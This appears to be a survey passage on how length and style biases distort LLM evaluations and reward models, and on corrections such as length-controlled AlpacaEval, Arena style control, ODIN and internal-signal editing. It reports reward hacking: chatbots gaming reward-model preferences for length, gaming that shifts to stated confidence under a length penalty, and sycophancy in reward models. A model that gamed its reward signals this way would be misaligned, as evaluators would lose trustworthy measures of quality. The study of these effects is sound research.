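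Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both sides' answers were equally long. They fitted the regression

probability of a win = logistic(model + φ·tanh(d/s) + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for the difficulty of each task. In the length term, d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of d, and φ is the weight on length. The tanh function levels off, so doubling an already large difference has little effect. After fitting the regression, the researchers set d to zero and recalculated the win rate.

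They tested the correction by asking chatbots to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Chatbot | Win rate: concise / normal / detailed | Length-controlled win rate: concise / normal / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3% | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 15.7 / 24.4% | 18.2 / 25.3 / 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6% | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2% |

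Across all the chatbots tested, the normalised standard deviation of the win rate over the three versions fell from 25% to 10%. Some of the remaining difference may reflect a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is weaker evidence because the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07) and the voters may favour long answers too.

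Dubois and colleagues fit φ separately for each chatbot, based on how its results vary with answer length. A chatbot that writes long, good answers keeps any advantage that doesn't depend on length. But if its longer answers win because they contain more useful detail, the regression attributes that gain to length and removes it along with the effect of padding.

A developer can exploit this by truncating answers. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Shrinking φ towards zero, so that the model term explains poor performance first, reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

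Less drastic manipulation also works. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one chatbot's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. Correcting for length also does not make a judge reliable in other respects. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that language-model judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

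### Formatting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators apply a similar correction to human votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists as features in the regression that produces the rankings. They measured the length difference as a share of the two answers' combined length. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) is therefore 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520.

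Length mattered far more than the other three. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

A chatbot's score keeps only the quality that voters reward at a given length and format. This method cannot separate quality from length when the same change both improves the content and lengthens the answer. Li and colleagues give the example of explaining the reasoning step by step. They used existing votes, so they could not tell how much of length's apparent effect came from better content, and they proposed randomised trials to find out.

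The correction also covers only the biases that the operators have noticed. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extended it to emojis and emotional tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators turned style control off by default for search tools in August 2025, because style affected votes on those tools differently. In May 2026 they added corrections for two biases in a new kind of vote. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured chatbots from the company whose chatbot had written the earlier replies.

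Developers have a strong incentive to look for any remaining biases. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators as saying that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised "to optimize for human preference". According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has since July 2026 also ranked chatbots with reward models based on its users' votes, so biases in those models can now affect rankings directly.

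### A separate output for length

*ODIN* tries to remove length from the reward model before training the chatbot. The reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and the developer trains both at once:

1. The sum of the two outputs has to predict which answer people prefer.
2. A penalty pushes the correlation between the quality output and length towards zero, and the correlation between the length output and length towards one.
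3. Another penalty keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal signals.
4. The developer discards the length output and trains the chatbot on the quality output alone.

The quality output's correlation with length was −0.03. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people's choices.

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | *ODIN* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| People preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
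| People preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The loss on clean data was less than one percentage point. A GPT-4 judge mostly rated chatbots trained with *ODIN* higher than other chatbots with answers of the same length, and eight student raters also preferred the *ODIN* chatbots.

But these figures imply that *ODIN* still picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. The near-zero correlation doesn't show this because it pools answers to different questions. If hard questions get long answers and low scores, for example, that pattern can cancel out a preference for the longer of two answers to the same question. During training, only comparisons between answers to the same question matter.

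Complete success would cause a different problem. Suppose quality has a correlation of 0.4 with length, and both have a variance of 1. The score closest to quality that is uncorrelated with length is

quality − 0.4 × length

This score takes 0.4 points from an answer for each standard deviation of extra length, even if the answer is just as good. Removing the correlation therefore removes both the reward for padding and the part of quality that correlates with length.

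### Reward models that penalise length

Some newer reward models show this kind of overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using wrong answers, concise correct answers and wordy correct answers. The oldest model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to prevent this, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

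Fein and colleagues corrected both errors by editing the models' internal signals:

1. They recorded the signals, a list of numbers h, for wordy and concise correct answers to the same questions.
2. The average difference between the two sets gave a direction p, scaled to length 1, that represents wordiness.
3. For each new answer, they subtracted the part of h that lies along p, leaving h − (p·h)p.

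Both versions of each answer were correct, so p should mostly reflect length rather than correctness. The researchers then had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to each maths question. Among answers to the same question, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On a broad test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

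Removing the feature completely worked less well for expressions of confidence, which carry information in some models. The table shows how the confidence label a reward model preferred on a correct answer correlated with whether the model could identify that answer as correct.

| Reward model | Unchanged | Half removed | Fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
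| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

For two of these three models, removing half of the signal either did no harm or helped, but removing all of it discarded most of the useful information.

The method also failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. The five models favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to favour a user's correct suggestion.

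### Teaching indifference to style

Causal methods try to remove only the direct effect of style. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does this by adding two kinds of artificial comparisons to the training data. In one, a language model improves or worsens an answer on something that matters, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. In the other, the developer pairs two answers with a question that neither addresses and labels them a tie, so the reward model learns not to favour an answer merely for its length or formatting.

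Unlike *ODIN*, this method allows scores to correlate with length, so a long answer can still score well for its content. It depends on the artificial edits changing only what they are meant to.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead separates causal from non-causal information inside the model. When maths answers were grouped by length, the groups' average scores had a standard deviation of only 0.03. This is a strong result on fixed answers, but it does not show how a chatbot would behave if trained on the scores.

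### When the gaming moves to another feature

Lamparth and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that suppressing one proxy can move gaming to another. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with one of the newer reward models and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels, one of which was zero.

| After training | No penalty | Largest penalty |
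|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have judged the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

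The formula for the best response suggests how this happens. Suppose length and confidence each have a variance of 1 in the chatbot's original answers and a correlation of −0.3, because cautious answers need extra words. A penalty that shortens answers by one standard deviation then raises confidence by 0.3 standard deviations, even though the reward model's weight on confidence has not changed.

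Overconfidence may not explain the whole fall in accuracy, since confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter answers may also have left the chatbot less room to work out the facts.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the gaming elsewhere or removes too much. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the reward model and the test answers fixed and changes only the starting chatbot. In the example above, a chatbot whose longer answers were more confident would become less confident under the same penalty.

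They also retested a published method that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval questions, it cut the average pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But after the correction, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers when comparing answers to the same question, and for three of them this bias was larger than the original one.

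None of the 30 published works surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without shifting the gaming to other features. Twelve found that answers improved after optimisation, but they did not report how other features changed, so they could not rule out such a shift.

They recommend optimising at least two different starting chatbots against the corrected reward model, then measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy in the chatbots' answers. This test would have exposed the problem with the length penalty, but it can't detect gaming that has moved to a feature nobody measures.
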